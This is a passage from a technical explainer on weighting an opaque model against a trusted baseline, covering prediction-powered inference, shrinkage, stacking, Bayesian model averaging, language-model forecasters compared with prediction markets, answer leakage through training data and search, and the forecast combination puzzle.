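compared with Var(Y)/n for the labels alone. If N is large, the method helps when the model's errors vary less than the outcomes do. If they vary more, it does harm.

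To prevent this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the correction by a tuning weight λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (average prediction on unlabelled cases − average prediction on labelled cases)

In the example, this is 50 + 3λ. Setting λ = 0 ignores the model, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The estimate is unbiased for every λ, because the term in brackets is zero on average, so only the variance matters:

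Var(Y)/n + λ²Var(f)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λCov(Y, f)/n

This is lowest when λVar(f)(1/n + 1/N) = Cov(Y, f)/n, and so

λ* = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

When unlabelled cases are plentiful, λ* is the slope of a regression of outcomes on predictions. λ differs from w because the labels remove the model's bias even at λ = 1, whereas w = 1 means adopting the model's answer, including its bias.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic simulated outcomes with a variance of 1, made predictions by adding noise to those outcomes, and used 10,000 unlabelled cases. The table shows the theoretical variances calculated for their three noise levels with 100 labels, as a share of the variance from labels alone.

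| Standard deviation of prediction noise | Original method | λ* | Tuned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

At the middle noise level, the original method gains nothing from the model, while the tuned one halves the variance. At the highest level, the original method is four times worse than ignoring the model, while the tuned one still gains 20%. The simulated intervals showed the same pattern. In practice, the analyst estimates λ* from the same labels, so the guarantee of never doing worse holds for large samples. With ten plots, the error in λ could outweigh the gain from the correction.

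Requiring an unbiased estimate limits how precise it can be. Plots that look identical from space still differ in yield, and no model can predict that part of the variation. Even with a perfect model and unlimited images, the variance of the tuned estimate can't fall below that unpredictable variance divided by n. Under the same conditions, the plain average of the model's predictions would have almost no error.

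### Correcting first, then shrinking

*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) combines the two ideas in a three-step method, PAS, for handling many parallel problems.

1. In each problem, compute the tuned, debiased estimate and its variance, v.
2. Shrink it toward the model's average prediction on the unlabelled cases, with weight w = v/(v + ω) on the model. Problems with noisier estimates shrink further.
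3. Choose ω, a single number shared by all the problems, to minimise an estimate of the total error.

A small ω means that the model's averages are close to the truth, so every problem leans on them. A large one leaves the debiased estimates nearly untouched. Choosing ω looks impossible, because the error depends on true values that nobody has. Li and Ignatiadis get round this with an unbiased risk estimate, a quantity that an analyst can compute from the data and that equals the expected squared error on average. For one problem it is

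(1 − 2w)v + 2wc + w² × (debiased estimate − average prediction)²

where c is the covariance between the debiased estimate and the average prediction. At w = 0 the formula reduces to v, the error of the debiased estimate. As w grows, the squared gap counts for more, and it stands in for the model's unknown bias. The covariance term is there because the debiased estimate already contains the model's predictions, so the gap between the two understates how wrong they might both be.

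For the twelve districts, v = 4, c = 0 and the average squared gap is 60/12 = 5, so the formula becomes 4 − 8w + 5w², which is lowest at w = 0.8. James–Stein gave 2/3 for the same data. The two weights differ only because this formula uses m where James–Stein uses m − 2, and the difference disappears as the number of problems grows. PAS needs many problems in any case. Li and Ignatiadis prove that its average error is no higher than that of the debiased estimates or of the model alone, but only in the limit of infinitely many problems. Their proof does not, however, assume normal errors.

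They tested it on two real datasets. The first task was to estimate the average star rating of each of 200 food products on Amazon from the text of the reviews, using either a general language model or a version tuned on reviews of other products. The second was to estimate the share of galaxies with spiral arms in each of 122 groups, using a neural network that classified images of the galaxies. They had labels for everything but hid 80% of them, and repeated the random split 200 times. The figures are mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

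| Method | Ratings, general model | Ratings, tuned model | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.07 |
| Model alone | 41.3 | 3.9 | 7.20 |
| Shrinking labels toward the model, no debiasing | 16.0 | 3.8 | 1.52 |
| PPI++ | 10.6 | 6.3 | 1.03 |
| PAS | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.89 |

The general model had higher error than the labels, but combining the two cut the labels' error by about two-thirds. Almost all of that reduction came from debiasing. With the tuned model, shrinkage mattered more, and PPI++ did worse than the model alone because it allows no bias. PAS had the lowest error in all three columns, with no input specifying which kind of model it was using.

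A simulation with 200 problems shows why it matters to debias before shrinking. With a deliberately flawed predictor, the error was 3.14 using the labels alone and 34.3 using the predictor alone. Shrinking the labels directly toward the predictor raised the error to 3.82, so a rule that sets its weight from the data can still do worse than ignoring the model. PAS, which debiases first, had an error of 2.50.

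Here too, estimates improve on average but some get worse. PAS came closer to the truth than the labels alone for 71% of products with the general model, 81% of products with the tuned model, and 67% of galaxy groups. Some of the remaining cases are due to chance in a particular split, since even a better method will sometimes be further from the truth. Still, anyone who needs the answer for one product can expect the model to make it worse about a quarter of the time.

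### When the sources disagree strongly

Suppose that eleven districts have small gaps, with a total squared gap of 40, and that in the twelfth the crews measured 50 while the model predicted 150. S is now 10,040 and w is 0.004. The twelfth estimate moves by only 0.4, which seems right. But all twelve districts share one weight, so this absurd prediction also removes almost all of the model's influence on the other eleven, which would have had a weight of 0.9 without the twelfth district.

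A forecaster could instead fix the variances and treat each district separately. If both errors are normal, with a variance of 4 for the measurement and 1 for the prediction, the best estimate is always four-fifths of the way from the measurement to the prediction. For a measurement of 50 and a prediction of 150, that gives 130, a figure that neither source supports. The stated uncertainty is also the same however far apart the two are. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) criticises standard Bayesian models because the spread of the answer does not grow when the prior and the data conflict, which results in "a false sense of certainty".

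A long-standing statistical remedy is to give one source a heavy-tailed error distribution, in which very large errors are rare but not practically impossible. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) traces this remedy to Bruno de Finetti in 1961, with a formal theory by Philip Dawid in 1973, Bruce Hill in 1974 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979.

Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 10 is so improbable that the calculation would sooner assume that the measurement is badly wrong. Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, makes the same error far less surprising. If the model's error follows a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, and the measurement's error stays normal with variance 4, the most probable value gives the model a weight of

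w = 20/(24 + d²)

where d is the distance between the prediction and the final estimate. The weight now falls as the disagreement grows. With a measurement of 50, the results are:

| Model's prediction | Estimate, normal errors | Estimate, heavy tail for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 54 | 54 |
| 60 | 58 | 52.5 |
| 70 | 66 | 51.0 |
| 150 | 130 | 50.2 |

Assigning the heavier tail to the opaque model lets it refine the trusted answer but not overturn it. This suits a model that is usually good but occasionally produces nonsense, and nobody has to recognise the nonsense for it to work. Each district gets its own weight, so one bad prediction no longer spoils the estimates for the others.

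The heavy tail has two drawbacks. A model that is wrong by 5 still pulls the estimate four-fifths of the way, so the heavy tail does not protect against moderate errors, which are probably more common than absurd ones. And if the model has correctly detected something extraordinary, the calculation discards that too. An opaque model is most valuable when it detects what the trusted source misses, which is also when the two disagree most.

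Choosing which source gets the heavy tail therefore determines in advance which one the estimate will follow when they disagree widely. If the measurement had the heavy tail instead, the estimate would move to the model as the gap grew. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* gives the heavy tails to the prior information, on the assumption that the data are trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable for weighed wheat but harder to justify when the trusted source is a simple model, which can also fail badly outside its range. Someone who understands that range could give the simple model the heavier tail whenever conditions fall outside it. The record contains too few extreme disagreements to show which source has the heavier tail.

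### Labels from where the model will be used

All of these methods need labels from the population in which the forecaster will use the model. Suppose the satellite model's estimates are 2 too high in the districts with harvested plots and 5 too high in a new region. Subtracting 2 still leaves the new region's estimates 3 too high, and harvesting more plots in the old districts only makes the agency more confident in the wrong answer. In simulations, Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, found that when the relation between a model's output and the truth varied between populations, the intervals from prediction-powered inference missed the true value more often as samples grew.

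Their remedy, developed at Meta, needs no labels from the new population but does need several earlier ones in which both the model's estimate and the true outcome are available. Each earlier population gives one observation of the model's bias. The average of these is the expected bias in the new population. Their variance, minus the part that sampling noise explains, measures how much the bias moves around. The analyst then subtracts the average bias and reports

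corrected estimate ± 1.96 × √(sampling variance + variance of the bias between populations)

More data from the new population can shrink the sampling variance but not the variance of the bias between populations. The sum of the two can also be used to calculate the weight. With the same variances of 4 and 1 as before, a bias variance of 5 raises the 1 to 6, which lowers w from 0.8 to 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4.

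Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues tested the adjustment on the share of toxic comments at 25 online publications, using a language model to classify the comments. The model's 95% interval overlapped the interval from human labels at 64% of publications without the adjustment and at 96% with it. Overlap is a lenient test, since two intervals can overlap while one of them misses the truth. The adjustment also widened the model's intervals from half the width of those from human labels to 1.3 times their width. The model had therefore appeared far more precise than it was, and a publication with its own human labels would have done better to use them. The method also assumes that the model's bias in a new population resembles its past biases, so it cannot correct for a change unlike any in the record. Its normal distribution for the bias may also understate rare, large failures.

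A forecaster who has even a few outcomes from the new population can do better. In SAGE, which Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026) set out in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, the forecaster has full records from an old population but only group averages from the new one, such as average demand for each product in a shop. These averages indicate the direction in which to adjust the old model, and the open question is how far to go. With n_old records behind the model and n_new behind the averages, the best step is

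step = (1/n_old + δ²) / (1/n_old + δ² + 1/n_new)

where δ² is the strength of the shift. A step of 0 keeps the old model, and a step of 1 trusts the new averages completely.

To estimate δ², the forecaster divides each difference between the old and new averages by its sampling error, after allowing for correlations between the differences. If nothing has changed, the squares of the results average about 1, and any excess over 1 is evidence of a shift. This is the James–Stein comparison of an observed gap with the gap that noise would produce. With 1,000 old records and 10 new ones, an average square of 1 gives a step of 0.01, while an average square of 2 gives δ² = 0.101 and a step of about 0.5. The estimate of δ² need not be precise, because any step up to twice the best one still improves on the old model on average.

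Zhang and Rothenhäusler predicted people's blood lead levels with models trained on American survey data from at least ten years earlier or later. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over 15 pairs of years.

| Method | Averages from 800 people | Averages from 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Old model unchanged | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Step that assumes no shift | 0.083 | 0.106 |
| Full step | 0.074 | 0.088 |
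| SAGE | 0.074 | 0.085 |
| Best step in hindsight | 0.074 | 0.078 |

Ten people were enough for about three-quarters of the possible improvement if the step allowed for a shift. If it assumed no shift, it wasted nearly all of the new information, because a thousand old records outweighed the ten new ones.

The lead model was a simple regression. To test an opaque model, the researchers trained a neural network on Medicare payments to Californian hospitals and adjusted its last layer using averages from 80 records in each of seven Midwestern states. The error fell by 26% to 39% in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin, but barely changed in Indiana and Missouri. SAGE's guarantees don't fully cover a network that learned its inner layers from the same old data. They also assume that the shift disturbs all parts of the data at random, so that changes in the averages indicate the size of the changes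 the averages don't show. SAGE still helped when some of the lead data departed from that pattern. But if a shift affected only something the averages leave out, δ² would look like zero and SAGE would keep the old model.

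## Letting the record set the weight: stacking

In stacking, the forecaster tries every possible weight on past cases that neither model used during fitting, and keeps the weight that would have predicted best. Unlike credibility formulas and shrinkage estimators, stacking doesn't pull the answer toward a reference point chosen in advance. David Wolpert proposed the idea in 1992, and Leo Breiman made it practical for regression in 1996. Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2024), in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, note that stacking is now widespread in industry and was part of successful entries to the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings.

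### Held-out predictions

With two models, stacking takes four steps.

1. Divide the record into parts, say ten.
2. Set one part aside, fit both models to the other nine, and use them to predict the part set aside. Repeat for each part, so that every case has a prediction from each model that its own outcome did not influence.
3. Choose the w between 0 and 1 that minimises the squared error of w × (opaque prediction) + (1 − w) × (baseline prediction) over these held-out predictions.
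4. Refit both models to the whole record and combine their future predictions with that w.

With more models, the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes the most thorough version, in which each part contains a single case.

Skipping the second step would give the opaque model too much weight. In the table, the baseline is a fixed rule, while the opaque model is flexible enough to reproduce any outcome in its training data.

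| Case | Outcome | Baseline | Opaque model, fitted with this case | Opaque model, fitted without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 50 | 52 | 54 |
| 2 | 57 | 60 | 57 | 58 |
| 3 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 38 |
| 4 | 53 | 55 | 53 | 51 |
| Mean squared error | | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The opaque model fits its training data perfectly, so it gets a w of 1 when judged on that data. On held-out predictions, it is exactly as good as the baseline, and the best w is 0.5. The blend then has a squared error of 2, compared with 4.5 for the opaque model alone. The error of 2 is biased low because the weight was chosen using the same four cases. But the in-sample weight would still be 1 with any number of cases.

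For two models, the third step gives the slope from the credibility calculation, set to 0 if it is negative and to 1 if it exceeds 1. Stacking leaves out the multiplier n/(n + K), so a weight of 0.5 from four cases counts as much as one from four thousand, even though the four-case weight has a standard error of about 0.26 in this example. Yao and colleagues found that with fewer than about five cases per model parameter, cross-validated scores became unreliable, which made the stacking weights unstable. A forecaster with a short record should therefore still shrink the stacking weight.

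Breiman tried several constraints on the weights and found that forbidding negative ones worked best in his experiments. If the weights also sum to one, the blend always lies between the two predictions. This rules out the gains from negative weights but limits the damage from a badly estimated correlation. The forecaster in the running example who wrongly set w at 1.33 would have stopped at 1, with a squared error of 1 instead of 2.2.

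### Why a narrow win should not take all the weight

Breiman consistently found that stacking did better than just picking the model with the better held-out score. Chen and colleagues proved a version of this finding for nested regressions, in which each larger model adds terms to the smaller one.

Take a simple regression and a flexible one with d extra terms. The flexible one always fits the training data better. Let G be the fall in total squared training error, divided by the variance of the noise. If the extra terms were worthless, G would still average d, because each term can fit some noise. An analyst who uses the Akaike information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between models, adopts the flexible model outright if G is above 2d and otherwise keeps the simple one. In the version of stacking that Chen and colleagues study, the weight on the flexible model when G is above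 2d is

w = 1 − τd/G

where τ is a constant that the analyst chooses. (This assumes that the simple model's own terms improve the fit by more, term for term, than the extra ones do.) With τ = 1 and five extra terms, w is 0.55 if G is 11, 0.75 if G is 20 and 0.95 if G is 100. The Akaike criterion would give the flexible model all the weight in all three cases. The ratio d/G is the share of the improvement that noise alone would be expected to produce, so the formula uses the same comparison as the James–Stein estimator. Nearly all the remaining weight goes to the simple model.

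The theorem states that the stacked model has a strictly lower expected squared error than the model the criterion selects, whatever the true relationship. It has several conditions:

- The noise is normal with a known variance.
- The data have not influenced which terms each model contains.
- The analyst judges the predictions at the same input values as in the training data.
- Each model has at least three more terms than the one before, or four if τ = 1.

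Chen and colleagues compare the minimum of three to the three parallel problems that James–Stein needs, but they don't know whether this minimum is necessary. The guaranteed gain is larger when there is little data or the signal is weak. Their method adds a penalty for complexity to the training error instead of using held-out predictions, so the proof doesn't quite cover stacking as people practise it.

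It also doesn't cover a neural network paired with a standard tariff. But the formula shows the problem with choosing only the better model. A G of 11 and a G of 100 lead to the same choice, though the first is much weaker evidence. One of Breiman's experiments suggests that averaging with simpler trees also makes it safe to use a more complex one. From 50 nested decision trees, the best single tree had 22 splits, while the stacked one had 33 and predicted better.

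### Bayesian model averaging when neither model is true

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one. That probability is proportional to the model's prior probability times the probability it gave to the observed data. If one of the models is true and the priors are right, no other weights do better on average. The weights converge on a single model as data accumulate, even if none of the models is true.

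Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The analyst has eight candidate models, normal distributions with the same spread and means of 1 to 8. Consider just the two nearest, with means of 3 and 4. Each new observation adds on average

(0.6² − 0.4²)/2 = 0.1

to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the model centred on 3. Starting from even odds, these are typically about 2.7 to 1 after ten observations, 150 to 1 after fifty and 22,000 to 1 after a hundred. The average therefore settles on 3 and stays wrong by 0.4 forever. Stacking the two means gives the second model a weight of 0.4, and the prediction converges on 3.4. In the same way, Bayesian averaging would eventually discard a baseline that was slightly worse than the opaque model, even if their errors largely cancelled.

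Duplicate models also distort Bayesian averaging. When Yao and colleagues added more copies of the model centred on 4, each with its own share of the prior, the average moved toward 4 and predicted worse. Stacking was unaffected, because the copies added no new predictions. A forecaster who used Bayesian averaging to combine one physics model with ten nearly identical neural networks would face the same problem.

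The weights also depend on prior assumptions that barely affect the predictions. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the example of a model whose mean has a vague prior with a standard deviation of 10. Raising the standard deviation to 100 hardly changes the model's predictions but cuts its weight relative to the other models by a factor of about ten. Many opaque models supply only predictions, with no prior to inspect.

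Stacking's advantage in accuracy can still be negligible. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small statistical programs to predict American counties' annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires, with 250 programs for each hazard. They discarded the programs that failed to run, fitted the rest to data from 20 counties, weighted them in both ways, and tested the results on ten other counties. They scored the predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual losses, so higher is better. This score is proper, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true probabilities.

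| Task | Largest weight, Bayesian averaging | Stacking weights | Score, averaging | Score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland floods | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfires | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Averaging put nearly all the weight on one program each time, as the theory predicts, while stacking spread it over two or three. Bhide and colleagues regard the spread as a more honest picture of uncertainty. But for floods, moving 41% of the weight to a second program left the score the same to three decimals. This suggests that the two programs made almost identical predictions, in which case splitting the weight between them neither improves the forecast nor expresses much doubt about it.

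### Weights that vary with the case

A single stacked weight depends on the mix of cases in the record. Suppose the best w is 0.8 for ordinary storms and 0.2 for storms that strengthen rapidly, and that the models disagree by similar amounts in both. If one storm in ten strengthens rapidly, stacking gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. In a season when half the storms strengthen rapidly, the best single weight would be 0.5, so 0.74 is far too high even though neither model has changed.

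Fitting a separate weight for each type of case would avoid this, but the weights for rare types would be mostly noise. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, compromise between the two. For two models, the weight for cases of type j is

w_j = 1/(1 + exp(−α_j)), with α_j drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ

The quantity α_j is the logarithm of the odds w_j/(1 − w_j), which keeps w_j between 0 and 1. If σ is 0, every type gets the same weight, as in ordinary stacking, and if σ is very large, each type gets its own weight. The method estimates μ, σ and the weights together from the record.

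Suppose the overall weight is 0.7, σ is 0.75, and rapidly strengthening storms would get a weight of 0.1 if fitted alone. With only a few such storms, the standard error of their α might be 1.5. The fitted α then keeps approximately a fifth of the difference between their separate α and the overall value, since 0.75²/(0.75² + 1.5²) = 0.2, and the weight is 0.56. With enough storms to reduce the standard error to 0.25, it keeps about nine-tenths of the difference, and the weight is 0.13. The fraction kept is Bühlmann's credibility factor again, applied to the weight instead of the claims.

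Pulling each storm type's weight toward the overall weight is risky when the model is opaque. A type absent from the record gets a weight of about 0.7 because the model did well on other storms. Someone who doubts that the model's skill carries over could instead pull the weights for rare types toward 0, as the sceptic's prior does.

Yao and colleagues offer two partial remedies. An analyst can specify that some types resemble each other, as they did with American states in an election forecast, so that the weights for a rare type draw mainly on data from similar types. For continuous inputs such as wind speed, they recommend letting the weight depend on how far the input lies above or below its median, since models usually predict better where they had more training data. The weight on the opaque model can then fall as conditions become unusual, but only if the record contains enough unusual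 cases to show that it should. A gate that sends each case to a single model is the extreme version, in which every w_j is 0 or 1.

### Language models against prediction markets

Forecasts of political and economic events are a direct test of these weights. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. The market is a trusted baseline, though not a simple one, because nobody can list every trader's reasons. But the mechanism is familiar. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by trading against it, though this works less well when few people trade.

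*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the opaque model, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several language-model agents search the news and estimate a probability independently. Another agent investigates their disagreements, and a formula then moves the result away from 50%. The researchers stacked the system's forecasts with market prices on two sets of questions. The table gives Brier scores, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

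| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Market | Fitted w (95% interval) | Blend, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB-Market: 76 questions from a public benchmark | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 (0.42–1.00) | 0.079 |
| MarketLiquid: 322 actively traded questions, each at five dates | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 (0.12–0.47) | 0.106 |

On the actively traded questions, the system was less accurate than the market, but a blend that gave the system a third of the weight was more accurate than either alone. On the other set, the system was more accurate than the market, and the blend was less accurate than the system alone.

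The accounting for disagreement from the first section explains the difference. Setting the slope of the combined error to zero gives

w = 1/2 + (baseline error − opaque error) / (2 × mean squared disagreement)

so a less accurate opaque model deserves some weight only if its extra error is smaller than the mean squared disagreement. The scores on MarketLiquid imply a mean squared disagreement of about 0.045, or typical differences of 21 percentage points. The extra error was only 0.015, and the formula gives 0.33. On FB-Market the implied disagreement was smaller, about 0.03, and even the ideal weight would have improved the system's score by less than 0.001. An error in estimating w could easily cost more than that.

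The 0.87 also understates how much the combined forecast relied on the market, because the opaque model already included much of the market's information. The system's score of 0.075 on FB-Market matches that of the version that received the market price as an input. Without the price, it scored 0.085.

In a later test, language models earned no weight. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, collected 150 questions from two prediction markets in September 2026 and saved what search engines returned while the questions were still open. Four language models made forecasts from this evidence. For 144 settled questions, the Brier scores just before the events were:

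| Forecast | Weight on the models' average | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four models | 1 | 0.219 |
| Equal blend | 0.5 | 0.189 |
| Mostly market | 0.2 | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0 | 0.176 |

Tao and colleagues fixed these weights in advance, but the weight stacking would have given can be calculated from the scores. The scores imply a mean squared disagreement of about 0.034, less than the models' extra error of 0.043, so the best w is slightly negative and stacking would set it to 0. With so few questions, the standard error of w would be about 0.19, so the data don't rule out a true weight of 0.2.

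The two studies used different systems and questions, so they don't show whether language models have improved or worsened relative to markets. Tao and colleagues excluded events that the market priced below 10% or above 90%, and more than half of the recorded forecasting occasions concerned standard sports bets. On those bets the models came within 0.004 of the market. Almost all of their shortfall came from other topics, such as album sales and review scores. If the disagreement on sports was between 0.01 and 0.025, the formula would give the models a weight of 0.3 to 0.4 on sports and little or no weight on other topics.

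A fitted weight is therefore specific to the population of questions it was fitted on. Someone who applied the FB-Market weight of 0.87 to MarketLiquid would have scored about 0.119, worse than the market alone. The weight is also specific to the whole forecasting system, including its search engine. In ForecastGym, changing the search engine moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models.

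### When the training data contain the answers

Stacking requires each model to predict cases that were not used to fit it. A forecaster can refit a small regression without those cases, but nobody can refit a commercial language model without the news stories that report how each past question turned out. Those stories contaminate the opaque model's record, so stacking gives it too much weight, for the same reason as in the four-case table.

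Suppose that on new questions the market has a Brier score of 0.12, the language model scores 0.16, and their mean squared disagreement is 0.06. The best weight on the model, w, is then 0.17. Now suppose that the model's training data revealed the outcomes of 30% of the questions in the record, and that it answers those perfectly. Its Brier score on the record falls to 0.112, the disagreement rises to 0.078, and stacking sets w at 0.55. On new questions that blend scores 0.127, which is worse than the 0.12 the forecaster would get by ignoring the model and using the market alone.

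In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) measured the effect with 15 language models that answered prediction-market questions without searching the web. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 70% of the questions settled before its training data ended correctly, but only 44% of later ones. Over 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher than that of ten larger commercial models. On the 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended, the gap was only 8.9%. Some of those 94 were collected later, but the gap was still small, at 13.4%, on the 48 from the original set.

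The ranking of individual models changed too. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from fourteenth to sixth. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.53. Some of the reshuffling is probably chance, since 94 questions are too few to rank 15 models reliably.

Weights fitted to a contaminated record can still help somewhat. Douven fitted a logistic regression, which allows negative weights, to 160 older questions and applied it to the 94 clean ones. It scored 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average. Douven attributes the gain to the models' errors complementing each other. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so much of the improvement may have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. A formula that uses just two of the models and always gives a probability between 27% and 73% scored 0.243.

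Web searches can leak answers even when training data do not. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, asking the search engines for pages published before the forecast date. One search engine, Exa, still returned results that nearly stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. A language model had a Brier score of 0.080 with those results, compared with 0.224 with results saved from another search engine while the questions were open. A forecaster who set the weight from such a test would rely almost entirely on the model.

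The AIA Forecaster's weights come from questions that had already been settled, so the same doubt applies to them. Alur and colleagues used a second language model to flag leaked information in the search results. Removing every flagged response barely changed the system's score on a larger benchmark, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But a manual check found that the flagging had missed 9 of 25 leaks, so some may have remained. They also tested the system on questions that were still open. On the 64 that closed within days, it scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with the system having real skill, but 64 questions provide little evidence about whether 0.33 is the right weight.

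The safest record contains only questions that opened after the model's release, with the evidence saved at the time, so every new version of the model starts with no record. Estimating w to within 0.1 would take more than 900 independent questions at the error and disagreement seen on MarketLiquid, and ForecastGym's first two-week batch had 144.

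## The case for equal or fixed weights

A forecaster who lacks the hundreds of independent cases needed to estimate w can fix w before looking at the record. The usual choice is an equal split, w = 0.5. People who favour this accept that 0.5 is almost certainly not the best weight, but argue that a weight fitted to a short or unstable record will usually be further from the best one.

### The forecast combination puzzle

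In practice the plain average often does better than weights from Bates and Granger's formula, which in theory give the lowest squared error. In a forecasting competition on 1,001 time series that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982, the plain average of several methods outperformed the individual methods. Robert Clemen reviewed two decades of such studies in 1989 and asked why the plain average works so well, and under what conditions other methods work better. In 2004 James Stock and Mark Watson combined many small models of output growth in seven developed countries. The combinations that adapted least to the data, including the plain average, were among the best, a pattern Stock and Watson called the forecast combination puzzle.

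The pattern has exceptions. In the 2018 M4 competition, which used 100,000 series, the second most accurate entry overall used a machine-learning model to weight nine standard methods according to 42 features of each series. The model learned its weights from many series at once, so it had far more data to learn from than a forecaster with one series. A plain average still came third on the yearly series.

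Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, give two reasons to think that published studies overstate how well the plain average performs. Researchers usually discard poor models before combining the rest, which leaves models that should get similar weights. They also tend not to emphasise the plain average when it does badly.

Duplicate models distort equally weighted averages, as they do Bayesian averaging. A plain average of one physics model and ten nearly identical neural networks gives the networks a combined weight of w = 0.91.

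### What a fitted weight costs

The best-known explanation of the puzzle is error in estimating the weights. In 2009 Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis considered two models whose best weights are exactly equal. A fitted weight will then miss 0.5, so fitting can only make the combined forecast less accurate. They concluded that the effect is small but large enough to explain the puzzle.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, add that a fitted weight can make the blend biased even when both models are unbiased. Suppose the fitted weight on the opaque model is 0.7 whenever its forecast is 2 above the baseline's, and 0.3 whenever it is 2 below. If the two situations are equally common, the blend is 1.4 above the baseline half the time and 0.6 below it the other half, so it is too high by 0.4 on average. Claeskens and colleagues conclude that a blend with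 fitted weights is not guaranteed to beat the plain average, or even the original forecasts.

The size of the estimation error follows from the arithmetic of combining two models. Let V be the variance of the difference between the two models' errors, σs² + σo² − 2ρσsσo, and let M be the combined squared error at the best weight, w*. If neither model is biased, then

squared error at w = M + (w − w*)² × V

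A weight fitted to n independent cases has a variance of about M/(nV). It is less precise when outcomes are noisy and more precise when the models disagree a lot. Its expected cost is therefore

V × M/(nV) = M/n

V cancels because large disagreements make a wrong weight more harmful but also make the best weight easier to find. Fitting the weight adds about 10% to the best achievable error after ten cases, and about 1% after a hundred. Equal weights add (0.5 − w*)² × V however long the record becomes. The two costs are equal when

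n = M / [(0.5 − w*)² × V]

Suppose the baseline has a squared error of 1.2, the opaque model has a squared error of 1, and their errors are unrelated. Then V = 2.2, and w* and M are both 0.545. Equal weights add 0.045² × 2.2, or about 0.0045, to the squared error, so the break-even point is 0.545/0.0045, or about 120 cases. With 20 cases, the fitted weight has a standard error of 0.11, while 0.5 is only 0.045 from the best weight.

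In the running example, where the squared errors are 4 and 1, V = 5, w* = 0.8 and M = 0.8. Equal weights add 0.3² × 5 = 0.45 to the expected squared error, and fitted weights do better after about 2 cases. The formula is rough for so few cases. If the errors are normal, fitting adds exactly M/(n − 2), which moves the crossover to about 4 cases.

The table gives the results for unrelated errors when the opaque model's squared error is 1.

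| Baseline's squared error | Best weight, w* | Extra error from equal weights | Cases to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.06% | 1,680 |
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.8% | 120 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 4% | 24 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 12.5% | 8 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 56% | 2 |

In 2020 Blanc and Setzer explained the puzzle as a trade-off between bias and variance, the two sources of error in the calculation. A fixed weight of 0.5 has no variance but is a biased estimate of w*. Fitting the weight leaves little bias but introduces variance, which falls only as the record grows. Instability over time is another explanation, because a weight fitted to old conditions may not suit new ones.

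Correlation between the models' errors multiplies the break-even number of cases by 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.8, w* moves from 0.55 to 0.72, which makes equal weights a worse choice and lowers the break-even number from 120 cases to about 43. But correlation seldom changes the conclusion when the models are very close in accuracy. In Bates and Granger's airline example, which had twelve months of data, the squared errors were 196 and 188. If those figures and the correlation between the errors are accurate, a fitted weight would need about 1,600 months to break even.

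The 2025 hurricane figures are average distances, which are only a rough substitute for squared errors, but they suggest that three days ahead, a weight fitted to DeepMind's opaque model and the GFS would beat equal weights after about two independent cases. Five days ahead, DeepMind's model and the European physics model were so close in accuracy that a fitted weight would need thousands of cases to break even with equal weights. The puzzle is therefore a reason to use equal weights only when the models are similarly accurate.

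### Why tests rarely settle the matter

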